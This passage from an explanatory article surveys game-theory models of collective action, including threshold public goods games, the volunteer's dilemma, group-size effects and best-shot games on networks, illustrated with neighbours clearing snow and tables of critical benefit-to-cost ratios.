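De Jaegher links the result to the common-enemy hypothesis in biology, which holds that harsh conditions make animals cooperate. When prey is bigger and takes more hunters to surround, each hunter's help can be more likely to decide whether the hunt succeeds. *Aspiration Dynamics of Multi-player Games in Finite Populations* (2014) finds a similar effect when people judge their payoff against a level they aspire to instead of copying others. In that model, high thresholds lower the synergy factor at which contributors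 come to outnumber non-contributors.

### When contributors share the work

Souza and colleagues added a threshold to the shared-cost game, so c is now the cost of the whole job. Their examples are the Amish raising a church and villagers stacking sandbags against a flood. If there are too few diggers to reach the threshold M, each loses c/M, as in the threshold snowdrift game of Broom and colleagues.

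We can find the equilibrium by following the money through an average group. A group with exactly M contributors contains M pivotal people, each of whom secures b for themselves by contributing. Contributors as a whole therefore break even when

M × b × (chance of exactly M contributors) = c × (average fraction of the job's cost that the group spends).

The fraction is 1 when the group reaches the threshold M, and n/M when only n people dig, with n below M. Dividing by b and by the fraction gives c/b as a function of the share of contributors, and the maximum of c/b sets the critical ratio. For five households and a threshold of three, the maximum is 1.24, reached when 53 per cent of people contribute, so the critical b/c is about 0.80.

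When the critical ratio is below 1, people can keep doing a job that costs more in total than it is worth to any one of them. Suppose the road is worth b = 4 to each household and clearing it has a total cost of c = 6, so b/c is 0.67. If four of the five households must dig, each of the four bears a cost of 1.5, and the street gains 20 in total. The critical ratio is then 0.55, so digging can last. If only two must dig, each bears a cost of 3, the critical ratio rises to 1.06, and digging dies out.

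The equation shows why in the extreme case, where the job needs all N people and all of them turn up. Each person is then pivotal, so the left side is N × b, while the group's total cost is still c. They break even at b/c = 1/N, which is 0.2 for five households. Souza and colleagues found numerically that, for thresholds above one, the critical b/c falls as the threshold becomes a larger fraction of the group, which they attribute to the effort being spread more evenly.

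With b = 4 and c = 6, the two drivers faced a prisoner's dilemma in which neither would shovel. If the drift is packed so hard that it opens only when both dig, neither driver can free-ride on the other's work. Each then does better by digging if the other digs, so the game becomes a stag hunt with a tipping point of c/(2b), or 75 per cent.

Souza and colleagues proved that there are exactly two mixed equilibria, the lower unstable and the upper stable, whenever the threshold is strictly between 1 and N and b/c is above the critical ratio. Peña and colleagues gave a much shorter proof, which starts from the last row of the first table. From left to right, the gains from digging change sign twice, from negative to positive to negative. They prove that as the share of contributors rises from 0 to 1, the average gain in a population cannot change sign more often than this row does. The pattern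 is the same for any positive cost that leaves a pivotal person better off, so the tipping point does not depend on whether contributors split the cost.

Souza and colleagues remark that the dynamics stay qualitatively the same if diggers split the full cost even when there are too few of them to reach the threshold, as in *Exerting Control in Repeated Social Dilemmas with Thresholds*. But with five households and a threshold of three, this rule raises the critical benefit-to-cost ratio from 0.80 to 0.95.

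### Do high thresholds help?

De Jaegher finds that cooperation is hardest at middle thresholds, while Souza and colleagues find that, once the job needs more than one person, raising the threshold further lowers the critical ratio. Most of the disagreement disappears once both use the same definition of cost. The table gives the critical ratio for five households in both games, with cost counted as either one share or the whole job. One share is c in the fixed-cost game and c/M in the shared-cost game, and the whole job is M shares.

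| Threshold M | Fixed cost, b divided by one share | Shared cost, b divided by one share | Fixed cost, b divided by the whole job | Shared cost, b divided by the whole job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.37 | 2.11 | 1.19 | 1.06 |
| 3 | 2.67 | 2.41 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 2.37 | 2.21 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

In both games, cooperation is hardest at intermediate thresholds if the benefit-to-cost ratio is calculated per share of the work, but if it is calculated for the whole job, cooperation is hardest at a threshold of two and gets steadily easier as the threshold rises. Sharing the work makes a modest difference at any given threshold, while the choice of ratio makes a large one.

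Whether the cost per share or the cost of the whole job stays constant depends on why the job needs more people. If twice as much snow falls, twice as many households may each have to do the same morning's work, so the cost per share stays constant. De Jaegher's larger prey is a case of this kind. If the same amount of snow has to be cleared before the next storm arrives, more people each do less, and the cost of the whole job stays constant. Souza and colleagues justify their threshold partly this way, citing the risk that a new drift blocks the road before the diggers finish.

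The other source of disagreement is what counts as success. A higher threshold raises the stable level of cooperation. In the fixed-cost game at b/c = 4, the stable share of contributors climbs from 29 to 100 per cent as the threshold M rises from one to five. But the tipping point, the share of contributors needed at the start, also rises, from zero to 71 per cent. The same pattern holds when contributors share the cost. With b = 4 and a whole job that costs 2, a threshold of two requires 8 per cent of people to contribute at the start, and the share then settles at 59 per cent. With a threshold of four, 37 per cent must contribute at the start, and the share settles at 97 per cent. Souza and colleagues make the same point about their own result.

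De Jaegher scores each threshold by multiplying the chance that cooperation takes hold by the chance that the job then gets done. De Jaegher treats every starting share of cooperators as equally likely, so a tipping point of 29 per cent gives a 71 per cent chance that cooperation takes hold. At b/c = 4 with a fixed cost, the scores for thresholds one to five are 82, 75, 61, 47 and 29 per cent, so each increase in the threshold lowers the score. At b/c = 2.5 they are 68, 43, 0, 25 and 20 per cent. Here, raising the threshold from three to four improves the score, but lowering it from three to two improves it more. De Jaegher accepts that when costs are low the effect of the threshold depends on the measure.

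Even this score overstates how well high thresholds do if digging is a new habit, because almost no one digs at first and every threshold above one then fails. High thresholds are better at preserving existing cooperation than at starting it.

### When extra hands add to the benefit

In the N-person stag hunt, contributors beyond the threshold increase the benefit, unlike in the models so far, where a fourth digger adds nothing to a road that three can open. Pacheco, Santos and colleagues (2009), in *Evolutionary dynamics of collective action in N-person stag hunt dilemmas*, give the example of lionesses in Namibia's Etosha National Park, where two cannot carry out a group hunt, three can, and four do better still. Each contributor pays a fixed cost c, and once the group reaches the threshold, each member gets the same return as in the linear public goods game.

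The synergy factor now takes the place of b/c, and its size relative to the group determines which of three outcomes occurs. In a group of five with a threshold of three, contributors die out if the factor is below about 3.31. Between 3.31 and 5 there is a tipping point and a stable mixture, as before. At a factor of 4, these lie at 41 and 82 per cent contributors. When all five contribute, each gets 4c, the same as in the all-or-nothing game at b/c = 4, where the tipping point was only 29 per cent. Cooperation is harder to start in the stag hunt because each member gets only 2.4c when only three contribute.

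Above a factor of 5, each contribution past the threshold returns more than c to the person who makes it. Nobody then gains by dropping out of a full group, and either everyone or nobody ends up contributing, depending on where the population starts.

People can also vary how much work they do, instead of only choosing whether to dig. *Evolutionary dynamics of continuous public goods games in structured populations* combines this with an S-shaped benefit curve.

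## Does a larger group make the job less likely to get done?

In most of these models, a larger group is less likely to get the job done if people are alike and the number of helpers needed is fixed, though the chance of success often levels off well above zero. Cooperation collapses completely if the number of helpers needed grows in proportion to the group while each helper's cost stays the same.

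The economist Mancur Olson made the classic case against large groups in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). He argued that larger groups fall further short of the best amount of a collective good and are less likely to obtain any of it.

### When one person is enough

In the equilibrium of the volunteer's dilemma, each household faces a probability of c/b that no other household calls the council. When b/c = 2, this is 50 per cent whatever the group size. The snow goes unreported only if the household itself also abstains, so the chance of failure is 50 per cent times its own probability of abstaining. With two households, each abstains half the time, and the snow goes unreported 25 per cent of the time. In larger groups each household abstains more often, and the chance of failure rises towards 50 per cent.

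The table gives the equilibrium at b/c = 2 for both versions of the game. As before, c is one contributor's cost in the fixed-cost columns and the whole job's cost in the shared-cost columns.

| Group size N | Fixed cost: each person contributes | Fixed cost: nobody does | Shared cost: each person contributes | Shared cost: nobody does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 67% | 11% |
| 5 | 16% | 42% | 26% | 22% |
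| 10 | 7% | 46% | 13% | 25% |
| 20 | 4% | 48% | 6% | 27% |
| Very large | close to 0 | 50% | close to 0 | 28% |

The risk of failure rises mostly while the group is still small. Under a fixed cost, going from two households to five adds 17 percentage points to the risk, and going from five to a whole city adds only 8. *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025) notes that experiments tend to confirm that each person's contribution falls as the group grows, but not that the group succeeds less often.

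A higher benefit-to-cost ratio lowers the risk of failure at every group size, but it also increases the proportional effect of group size. Under a fixed cost, the chance of failure rises from (c/b)² in a pair to c/b in a very large group. At b/c = 10, it rises tenfold, from 1 to 10 per cent.

For shared costs, the large-group limit follows from a property of the equilibrium derived earlier: a fraction c/b of the groups that get the job done have a lone contributor. Let a be the average number of contributors in a group. In a very large group where each person rarely contributes, the chance that nobody does is e^(−a), and the chance that exactly one person does is a × e^(−a). So

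a × e^(−a) = (c/b) × (1 − e^(−a)),

and multiplying both sides by e^a and by b/c gives

e^a = 1 + a(b/c).

At b/c = 2 the solution is a ≈ 1.26, so about 28 per cent of groups have nobody digging. At b/c = 10, a is about 3.6 and that share falls below 3 per cent.

Because a settles at a fixed number, the share of people who contribute must shrink as a/N. Zheng and colleagues found this 1/N rule and confirmed it with simulations of 5,000 agents at b/c = 1.25, 2 and 5. They also gave a short formula for the share in large groups,

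x ≈ 2(1 − c/b) / [(N − 1)(2 − c/b)],

and its constant is too low. At b/c = 2 it implies 0.67 contributors per group, about half the true number, and a 51 per cent chance that nobody digs. The formula never gives more than one contributor per group on average, however valuable the job. The error comes from treating Nx, the average number of contributors, as close to zero. As Fontanari and Santos point out, that is correct only when b is barely above c. The mistake doesn't affect the 1/N rule or the simulations, which Zheng and colleagues compared with their exact equation.

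### When several people are needed

When the threshold is above one, group size also affects whether anyone contributes at all. In the fixed-cost game, contributions can last only if b/c is at least 1 divided by the highest possible chance of being pivotal. How this critical ratio changes with N depends on how the threshold changes with N.

Suppose first that two people can clear the road however long the street is. A household is pivotal when exactly one of the other N − 1 digs, which is most likely when each digs with probability 1/(N − 1). The chance is then

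(1 − 1/(N − 1))^(N−2),

which is 0.42 for five households and falls towards 1/e, or 0.37, as the street grows. The critical ratio therefore rises from 2.37 to about 2.72 and stops there. Nöldeke and Peña prove that it levels off in this way for any fixed threshold. For a threshold of three the limit is 3.69.

If more than half the street must dig, a household is most likely to be pivotal when the others each dig with probability 1/2. The number of others who dig then has a standard deviation of half the square root of N − 1. The chance that exactly the number needed to make the household pivotal turn out is inversely proportional to this standard deviation, so the critical ratio grows roughly with the square root of N. A street with four times as many households needs about twice the ratio.

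| Group size N | Critical b/c when two people are needed | Critical b/c when a bare majority is needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.37 | 2.67 |
| 21 | 2.65 | 5.7 |
| 101 | 2.70 | 12.6 |
| 1,001 | 2.72 | 39.6 |

A single, high enough benefit-to-cost ratio can sustain contributions in groups of any size if the job needs a fixed number of helpers. But if the job needs a fixed share of the group, any given ratio becomes too low once the group is large enough.

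These figures assume that each contributor's cost stays the same as the group grows, but each person in a majority of 101 can often do less work than each person in a majority of five. If the whole job costs the same in both groups and the required helpers split that cost equally, the critical ratio of b to the cost of the whole job falls from 0.89 for five people to 0.25 for 101. When a majority must help, a larger group makes cooperation harder only if it also brings more work, as when a longer street has more snow to clear.

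Even when contributions survive in a larger group, the job is less likely to get done. Nöldeke and Peña varied the group size while keeping the threshold fixed. In the stable mixture, which is the best outcome available to people who all behave alike, each person's probability of contributing, the chance of success and the average payoff all fall as the group grows. On the street that needs three diggers at b/c = 4, the road opens 86 per cent of the time with five households and 57 per cent with 21, and the figure approaches 49 per cent as the number of households grows without limit.

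If b/c is below the limiting critical ratio, the decline ends in a sudden drop to zero. In Nöldeke and Peña's example, the threshold is six and b/c = 5. A group of ten gets the job done about 80 per cent of the time and a group of 22 about 47 per cent, but in a group of 23 nobody contributes.

Larger groups can have more contributors on average and still succeed less often. Nöldeke and Peña show that when the benefit-to-cost ratio is high (above about 8.9 for a threshold of two), the average number of contributors rises with group size once the group is large. Success still becomes less likely because the number of contributors varies more between groups, so more groups have too few while others have more than they need.

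Some jobs get done only if no more than a fixed number of people shirk, so the number of contributors needed is N minus the number who may shirk. Peña, Heifetz and Nöldeke (2024), in *The shirker's dilemma and the prospect of cooperation in large groups*, suggest the example of a hacker who attacks an organisation only if enough employees have left a way in. In the stable mixture of contributors and shirkers, the share of contributors rises towards 100 per cent as the group grows, while the chance of success can rise or fall, depending on the cost. But cooperation takes hold only if enough people already contribute. If one person may shirk and b/c = 4, the share needed is about 50 per cent in groups of five, 89 per cent in groups of 21 and 98 per cent in groups of 101.

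### How much of Olson's claim holds

In models with identical people and a fixed threshold, larger groups are less likely to succeed and fall further short of what they could achieve, as Olson argued. With b = 4 and a fixed cost c = 2, people who took turns to call would average 3 each in a pair and almost 4 in a very large group. In equilibrium they average 2 in both, so the shortfall grows from 1 to almost 2.

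His summary about common interests holds less generally. When several people are needed, each person's payoff falls with group size, but in the volunteer's dilemma it stays at b − c for any number of people. When contributors share the cost of a job that one person can do, the payoff rises slightly as the group grows. With b = 4 and c = 2, it is 2.67 in a pair and 2.80 in a group of five, and it approaches 2.86 in very large groups. The job fails more often in the larger group, but having more people to divide the cost more than makes up for this.

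The assumption that people are identical matters even more. In *Organizing for Collective Action* (Battaglini and Palfrey, 2024), each person has a private cost drawn from a range that starts at zero. Only people with low enough costs contribute, and a larger group is more likely to include someone whose cost is close to zero. If one volunteer is enough and costs are spread evenly between zero and twice the benefit, the job gets done 56 per cent of the time in a pair, 68 per cent in a group of five and 94 per cent in a group of 100. The chance approaches 100 per cent as the group grows.

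With higher thresholds, the outcome depends on how fast the threshold M rises with N. Battaglini and Palfrey prove that if M grows more slowly than N^(2/3), success becomes certain in the limit, and that if M grows faster, nobody contributes once the group exceeds some size. Roughly, this is because the chance of being pivotal is at best proportional to 1/√M. People contribute only if their cost is below b times that chance, so the share of willing people is also at best proportional to 1/√M, but the job requires a share of M/N. A large group therefore has enough willing people only if M/N shrinks faster than 1/√M, so M must grow more slowly than N^(2/3). If the group becomes 1,000 times larger, for example, the threshold can rise a little less than 100-fold.

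A job that needs a fixed share of the group therefore still fails when the group is large, as Olson would expect. Battaglini and Palfrey, in *Dynamic Collective Action and the Power of Large Numbers*, find that even when people have time to respond to one another, very large groups succeed almost at once or not at all, again depending on how fast the threshold grows with group size.

### When the group is nearly the whole population

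The results so far assume that each group is a tiny sample from a huge population. Souza and colleagues calculated what happens when groups contain a large part of a population of 50. With a threshold of five and a b/c of 5, raising the group size from 10 to 20 to 40 kept narrowing the range of conditions in which contributors out-earned non-contributors. When the group was the whole population, contributors always did worse.

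This happens because people in these models copy whoever earns more. If everyone belongs to one group, everyone gets the same benefit but only contributors bear the cost, so contributors always earn less than non-contributors. On a street of five households that copy only one another, with b = 4 and c = 2, a lone digger earns 2 and the other four earn 4. The digger then copies an idle neighbour, the road stays shut, and everybody gets nothing.

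Biologists call this the spite effect, after work by W. D. Hamilton in 1970, because a person can gain ground by giving up a benefit if the others lose more. For a threshold of one, its size is easy to work out. A lone contributor in a population of Z people earns b − c. Each non-contributor shares a group with that person with probability (N − 1)/(Z − 1), and earns b when that happens. The contributor therefore out-earns the average non-contributor only if

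b/c > (Z − 1)/(Z − N).

In a population of 50, the critical benefit-to-cost ratio is about 1.2 for groups of 10, 1.6 for groups of 20 and 4.9 for groups of 40. No ratio is high enough when the group is the whole population.

The effect depends on people imitating those who are better off. Someone who considered only their own payoff would keep digging on that street, since stopping lowers it from 2 to 0. Souza and colleagues expect spite to matter in communities such as the Amish, where everyone helps raise a church and benefits from it, and suggest that this may be why such communities often enforce participation.

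### When groups keep changing size

Real groups vary in size, and people move between them. Fontanari and Santos modelled casual groups, such as pedestrians or children in a playground, in which lone people join groups and members leave to be alone. Each person contributes either in every group or in none. Groups form and dissolve much faster than people copy one another's behaviour, so each person's payoff is an average over many group sizes.

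Because one contributor is enough and contributors share the cost, free-riders would always survive in groups of a fixed size above one. In casual groups they can disappear entirely, because people spend some time alone, when a free-rider gets nothing and a contributor gets b − c.

For example, suppose that half of all groups are lone people and half are pairs, and that nearly everyone contributes. A contributor gets b − c alone and b − c/2 in a pair, for an average of b − 0.75c. A rare free-rider gets nothing alone and b in a pair, for an average of 0.5b. If b/c is above 1.5, contributors get more and free-riders die out.

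The effect of average group size on this critical ratio depends on how people choose groups. If lone people join groups of every size at the same rate, the ratio is about 7.4 for an average size of five and rises without limit as the average grows. If groups instead attract newcomers in proportion to their size, many people end up in a few big groups, but many groups still have only one member. The critical ratio is then about 1.5 for an average size of five and never exceeds 1.64.

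That last result depends on how the groups are averaged. Fontanari and Santos give each group equal weight, so a lone person counts as much as a crowd of fifty. But a randomly chosen person is more likely to be in a large group than equal weighting implies. In the example with lone people and pairs, half the groups are lone people but only a third of the people are alone. Weighting each group by its size raises the critical ratio there from 1.5 to 2. Fontanari and Santos acknowledge that under this weighting the ratio needed to eliminate free-riders is no longer capped at 1.64 and grows without limit as groups get larger. Weighting by size fits a town better if everyone in it is in some group at the same time.

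## Who ends up shovelling when neighbours on a network respond to each other?

Economists usually take the network as fixed and assume each person chooses the best reply to what their neighbours do. Each person sees which neighbours are already shovelling and decides whether it is worth going out. In most simulations, by contrast, people meet at random or copy neighbours who earn more.

### One shoveller within reach

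The standard example is the best-shot game. A person gets b if they or at least one of their neighbours contributes, and each contributor bears a fixed cost c, which is less than b. On a street, a household that shovels clears the snow outside its own door and its neighbours' doors, but no further. Each household bears the cost at most once and benefits only from its own work or its neighbours', so it does not play in a separate group around each neighbour. If everyone is a neighbour of everyone else, the game is the volunteer's dilemma.

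As in the volunteer's dilemma, a household does best to shovel only if none of its neighbours does. So in an equilibrium where no household chooses at random, no two neighbours both shovel, and every household that stays in has a neighbour who shovels.

The stable groups of shovellers, those that meet these two conditions, are exactly what graph theorists call maximal independent sets. A set of people is independent if no two of them are neighbours, and an independent set is maximal if adding anyone else would put two neighbours in it. Every network has at least one such set. You can find one by going down a list of the houses in any order and adding each house to the shovelling rota unless one of its neighbours is already on it.

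In *Public goods in networks*, Bramoullé and Kranton (2007) established this link in a richer model, where people also choose how much to do. Each extra hour of work is worth less than the last, so everyone wants the same total done in their own neighbourhood, say one morning's work, and does whatever their neighbours leave undone. An outcome in which some people, the specialists, each do a whole morning's work and the others do nothing is an equilibrium if and only if the specialists form a maximal independent set. Every network therefore has an equilibrium in which some people free-ride on others, and many networks have no other kind.

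### A ring and a star

Suppose six houses, A to F, stand around a circular close, so that each has a neighbour on either side. Two opposite houses, such as A and D, can do all the shovelling, because each covers itself and the houses next to it. It is also an equilibrium for three alternate houses, A, C and E, to shovel, although two would be enough. None of the three can stop and still be covered, because neither of its neighbours shovels.

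In a star network of six houses, one house (the hub) is linked to the other five (the leaves), which are not linked to each other. Either the hub shovels for everyone, or all five leaves shovel and the hub stays in. In the table, c is one contributor's cost, and the payoffs are for b = 4 and c = 2.

| Network | Who shovels | Number of such equilibria | Total cost | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
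| Ring of six | two opposite houses | 3 | 2c | 3.33 |
| Ring of six | three alternate houses | 2 | 3c | 3.00 |
| Star of six | the hub | 1 | c | 3.67 |
| Star of six | the five leaves | 1 | 5c | 2.33 |

Every house gets a clear road in all of these equilibria, so they differ only in how much work people do and who does it. *Mapping Game Theory to Quantum Systems* (2025) singles out the equilibria with the most contributors because they have the fewest free-riders. In this game, those equilibria are also the most wasteful. On the star, they take five times as much work as the least wasteful equilibrium.

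According to *Classifying Convergence Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Graphical Games Using Distributed* (2021), neighbours who take turns responding to one another reach an equilibrium within two rounds from any starting point. After the first round, no two neighbours are both shovelling, because whoever decided later would have seen the other shovelling and stayed in. In the second round, anyone whose road is still blocked goes out. If all six households on the ring instead start indoors and react at the same moment, they keep alternating between all going out and all staying in.

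Which equilibrium the houses reach depends on the order in which they decide. Suppose nobody is out at first and the houses decide one at a time in random order. On the ring, the first house to decide goes out and its two neighbours stay in. If the middle one of the three remaining houses decides before the other two, which happens one time in three, the close ends up with only two shovellers. On the star, the hub shovels only if it decides first, which happens one time in six. Otherwise a leaf goes out, the hub stays in, and the other four leaves have to clear their own snow.

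When houses can vary their effort, the arrangements with the least total shovelling also become unstable. Suppose A and D each do a full morning on the ring, and A does five minutes less. B and F each add five minutes to make up for it. A now has ten minutes of help, so it cuts back by ten, and B and F add ten each. This continues until A does nothing and B, D and F do a morning each. That arrangement of three alternate houses is stable, because each idle house has two shovelling neighbours and doesn't need to react when one of them does slightly less. Bramoullé and Kranton's general condition for stability is that every non-contributor has at least two contributing neighbours. On the star, the arrangement where the leaves shovel meets this condition, and the one where only the hub shovels doesn't. So on both networks, the stable equilibrium is the one with more total shovelling.

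That result depends on households being able to adjust their effort by small amounts. If a household can only shovel or not shovel, small slips cannot occur, and a contributor who stops loses b − c.

The ring also has an equilibrium without specialists, in which each of the six houses does a third of a morning. The total is two mornings, the same as when A and D do everything. The star has no such equilibrium. If the hub did only part of a morning, each of the five leaves would make up the difference, and the hub could then cut back further until it did nothing.

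### An extra link can make things worse

Adding a link gives people access to another neighbour's work, but it also gives them another chance to leave the work to somebody else. *Network Games* (Galeotti, Goyal and colleagues, 2006) illustrates this with two separate stars, each with a hub and five leaves. If only the two hubs contribute, they do the work for all twelve people, and with b = 4 and c = 2 the total payoff is 44.

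If the two hubs are then linked, each would rather leave the work to the other, so they can't both contribute in equilibrium. If one hub contributes, the other doesn't, and the second hub's five leaves have to contribute themselves, which makes six contributors and a total payoff of 36. If neither hub contributes, all ten leaves do, and the total payoff is 28. Both outcomes were already equilibria before the link, so the link only removes the best equilibrium, in which both hubs contribute.

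A link between one hub and a leaf of the other star does no such harm, because that leaf was not contributing anyway. Bramoullé and Kranton conclude from cases like the two hubs that people can be better off overall when a network is missing some links.

### Why the ratio drops out

The benefit-to-cost ratio does not affect these results as long as it is above 1. The ring has the same five equilibria at b/c = 1.1 as at b/c = 100. People can see whether a neighbour is shovelling, so they never have to weigh the cost against the chance that nobody else will act. Splitting the work between neighbours who dig together makes no difference either, because the best reply stays the same.

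The benefit-to-cost ratio matters again when people must decide without knowing what their neighbours will do. Suppose the six houses on the ring decide at the same time and all shovel with the same probability. Each house and its two neighbours are then in the same position as a group of three in the volunteer's dilemma. At b/c = 2, each house shovels 29 per cent of the time and finds its road blocked 35 per cent of the time. At b/c = 10, the figures are 68 and 3 per cent.

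When people can see each other, the road gets cleared at any benefit-to-cost ratio above 1, but who clears it and how much effort they waste remain open. Laboratory experiments are needed to find out which equilibrium real people settle on.

### When two houses in each neighbourhood must dig

Suppose the snow is deeper, and the road outside a house opens only if at least two of three houses dig, namely the house itself and its two neighbours. Each house that digs loses c whether or not the road opens. A house's digging now decides whether its road opens only when exactly one of its neighbours digs, so it digs in that case and stays in otherwise.

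It is stable for nobody to dig, as it was in a single group with a threshold of two. The other stable outcome on the ring is a repeating pattern of two who dig and one who does not. If A, B, D and E dig, each of them has exactly one digging neighbour and is needed. C and F each have two digging neighbours, so they do not need to dig. Every road opens, at a total cost of 4c.

This pattern is the only one possible, apart from nobody digging. A digger must have exactly one digging neighbour, so diggers come in pairs. The household next to a pair must stay in, and it will do so only if its other neighbour also digs, which starts the next pair. The pattern therefore fits a ring only if the number of households is a multiple of three, as Gilboa and Nisan (2022) found in *Complexity of Public Goods Games on Graphs*. On a ring of five or seven households, nobody digs in any equilibrium where households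 don't randomise, however valuable the road is. By contrast, five households in a single group that needs two diggers have ten possible stable pairs.

Nobody digs on the star either. If the hub dug, every leaf would have exactly one digging neighbour and would join in. The hub would then have five digging neighbours and would stop, and the leaves would stop after it. The shape of the network can therefore rule out cooperation that the payoffs alone would allow.

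The repeating pattern also allows cooperation at any benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) above 1. If the houses on the ring instead all randomize with the same odds, the chance that exactly one of a house's two neighbours digs is at most 1/2, so digging can be worthwhile only if b/c is at least 2.

If all three houses in each neighbourhood have to dig, then everyone digging and nobody digging are both stable on a ring of any size.

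### Knowing only how many neighbours you have

People often have to decide before they know who will be around them. Galeotti and colleagues give the example of people who choose whether to get vaccinated knowing roughly how many others they will meet, but not who. In their model, each person knows how many neighbours they have, k, and how common each value of k is among the people they might be linked to.

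Take the best-shot game again, and let y be the chance that a randomly chosen neighbour contributes. As in the volunteer's dilemma, contributing is worthwhile if the chance that nobody else does is at least c/b. For someone with k neighbours who choose independently, this means that

(1 − y)^k ≥ c/b.

The left side shrinks as k grows, because a person with many neighbours can be more confident that one of them will act. People with fewer neighbours than some cut-off therefore contribute, people with more don't, and those exactly at the cut-off may do either. Galeotti and colleagues prove that there is only one such equilibrium. If everyone has the same number of neighbours, the condition becomes the volunteer's dilemma equation for groups of k + 1.

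A higher benefit-to-cost ratio raises the cut-off only slowly. If neighbours contribute half the time, each additional neighbour doubles the ratio a person needs to contribute. As more people contribute, y also rises, which makes well-connected people even less willing to contribute.

For example, suppose that a neighbour is equally likely to have one neighbour or two.

- If b/c is between 2 and 4, everyone with one neighbour contributes and nobody with two does.
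- Below 2, only some of those with one neighbour contribute. At b/c = 1.25, 40 per cent of them do.
- Above 4, some of those with two neighbours join in. At b/c = 10, 37 per cent of them do, and the chance that a person with two neighbours gets no benefit falls to 6 per cent, from 25 per cent at ratios between 2 and 4.

Galeotti and colleagues work out what happens if everyone becomes better connected, using a benefit-to-cost ratio of 2.56. In the population just described, people with one neighbour contribute, so a random neighbour contributes half the time. If each neighbour has two or three links instead, people with two links contribute three quarters of the time and those with three never do. The largest number of links at which people contribute rises from one to two, yet a random neighbour contributes only 37.5 per cent of the time. People with two neighbours are more willing to contribute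 than before because each of their neighbours is less likely to contribute.

People with more neighbours shovel less and end up better off. In the first of these populations, someone with one neighbour ends up with 61 per cent of b after the cost of shovelling, while someone with two neighbours gets 75 per cent of b on average without shovelling. The total cost is higher as a result, because the work of a person with many neighbours would often reach the most people. Galeotti and colleagues note that, with this limited information, the star keeps only the equilibrium in which the hub doesn't shovel, which has five times the total cost of the one in which the hub does.

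These results assume either that the number of links a person has is independent of how many their neighbours have, or that well-connected people tend to have poorly connected neighbours. If people also know how many neighbours each of their neighbours has, an equilibrium of the same general kind still exists, but there can be others in which well-connected people do not always do less.

Who contributes also depends on the payoffs. If each contributing neighbour makes a person's own contribution more valuable, as when learning a language that others also speak, well-connected people contribute more, and adding links encourages everyone to contribute.

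### How hard are these equilibria to find?

Finding an equilibrium of the best-shot game is easy, since it is enough for people to take turns choosing their best reply. Klimm and Stahlberg (2023), in *Complexity of equilibria in binary public goods games on undirected graphs*, proved that best replies also reach an equilibrium reasonably quickly in any game where people contribute until a certain number of neighbours do, even if that number differs from person to person. Finding a good equilibrium is harder. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Computing Equilibria in Binary Networked Public Goods Games*, point out that best replies may miss the best one, as they do most of the time on the ring and the star. Gilboa and Nisan proved that, for any threshold above one, even deciding whether a network has an equilibrium in which anybody contributes is NP-complete, so a proposed equilibrium is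 quick to check, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly on every large network. Gilboa (2023), in *A Characterization of Complexity in Public Goods Games*, extended the result to every rule under which people stop contributing at some number of contributing neighbours, start again at a higher number, and eventually stop for good.

When links run one way, even the best-shot game can lack an equilibrium without chance. Suppose three people stand in a circle and each one's work helps only the next. If the first contributes, the second need not, so the third must, and then the first need not. Equilibria with chance always exist, but Papadimitriou and Peng show in *Public Goods Games in Directed Networks* (2021) that they are hard to compute in general. In *Public Goods Games in Directed Networks with Constraints on Sharing* (2025), Deligkas, Gutin and colleagues limit how many neighbours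 each contributor can help, as the number of free seats limits how many people a driver can take. With a limit of two or more, deciding whether an equilibrium without chance exists is NP-complete, even if everyone can be reached from everyone else along the links. These results concern worst-case networks, which streets rarely resemble. Yu and colleagues give fast methods for networks without loops and for groups in which everyone is linked. Yang and Wang extend them to networks that are close to loop-free in *A Refined Study of the Complexity of Binary Networked Public Goods* (2020).

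## Do networks raise or lower cooperation in simulations?

In simulations of the snowdrift game, networks usually end up with more contributors than random groups when the benefit-to-cost ratio is high, and fewer when it is low. This pattern can weaken or reverse if the simulated people follow a different rule for changing their behavior.

People in most simulations copy neighbours who earn more instead of choosing best replies, so nobody works out whether digging is worthwhile.

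### How a simulation runs

A typical simulation has five steps.

1. The researcher links, say, 1,000 people in a network and makes a random half of them contributors.
2. Everyone plays with their neighbours, either in separate two-person games or in the groups that they and their neighbours host, and adds up the payoffs.
3. The computer picks one person at random, and then one of that person's neighbours.
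4. The person compares the two payoffs and copies the neighbour's habit with a probability that depends on the difference.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until everyone has had thousands of chances to change. The researcher then averages the share of contributors over a long final stretch and starts again from a new random mixture.

Step 4 varies most between studies.

| Rule | What a person does | Can contributing return after it dies out? |
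|---|---|---|
| Proportional imitation | picks a neighbour and, if that neighbour earns more, copies them with a probability proportional to the gap | no |
| Fermi rule | picks a neighbour and copies them with probability 1/(1 + e^(−β × gap)) | no |
| Copy the best | copies the neighbour who earns most, if that neighbour earns more than they do | no |
| Best reply | ignores other people's payoffs and does whatever pays best against the neighbours' current habits | yes |

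Under the Fermi rule, people sometimes copy a neighbour who earns less. β sets how much payoffs matter. When β = 1, a person has a 73 per cent chance of copying a neighbour who earns 1 more and a 27 per cent chance of copying one who earns 1 less. Most formulas for the critical ratio on a network assume weak selection, meaning that β is close to zero. Some recent simulations, such as *NetworkGames* (2025), use language models instead of fixed rules to make the choices.

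Results also depend on how long a simulation runs. Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2008) argue in *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation* that an influential earlier survey of games on grids got some results wrong because its simulations needed to run more than ten times longer to settle.

### Two-person games on a grid

Nowak and May showed in 1992 that cooperators can survive in the prisoner's dilemma when players are placed on a grid, and many researchers concluded that networks favour cooperation in general. In 2004 Hauert and Doebeli reported that a grid often reduces cooperation in the snowdrift game.

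Hauert, in *Evolutionary Dynamics*, compares the two games on the same grid of 100 by 100 people. Each person plays a two-person game with each of four neighbours and revises their strategy by proportional imitation. In the donation form of the prisoner's dilemma, contributors always die out if people meet at random. On the grid, they survive if the benefit b is more than about 14 times one contributor's cost c, because they form compact patches where they mostly meet one another.

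In the snowdrift game, where c is the cost of the whole job, contributors disappear from the grid when the benefit-to-cost ratio b/c falls below about 1.24. At that ratio, about 32 per cent of players would still contribute if they were paired at random. The grid has more contributors than random pairing only when the ratio is high.

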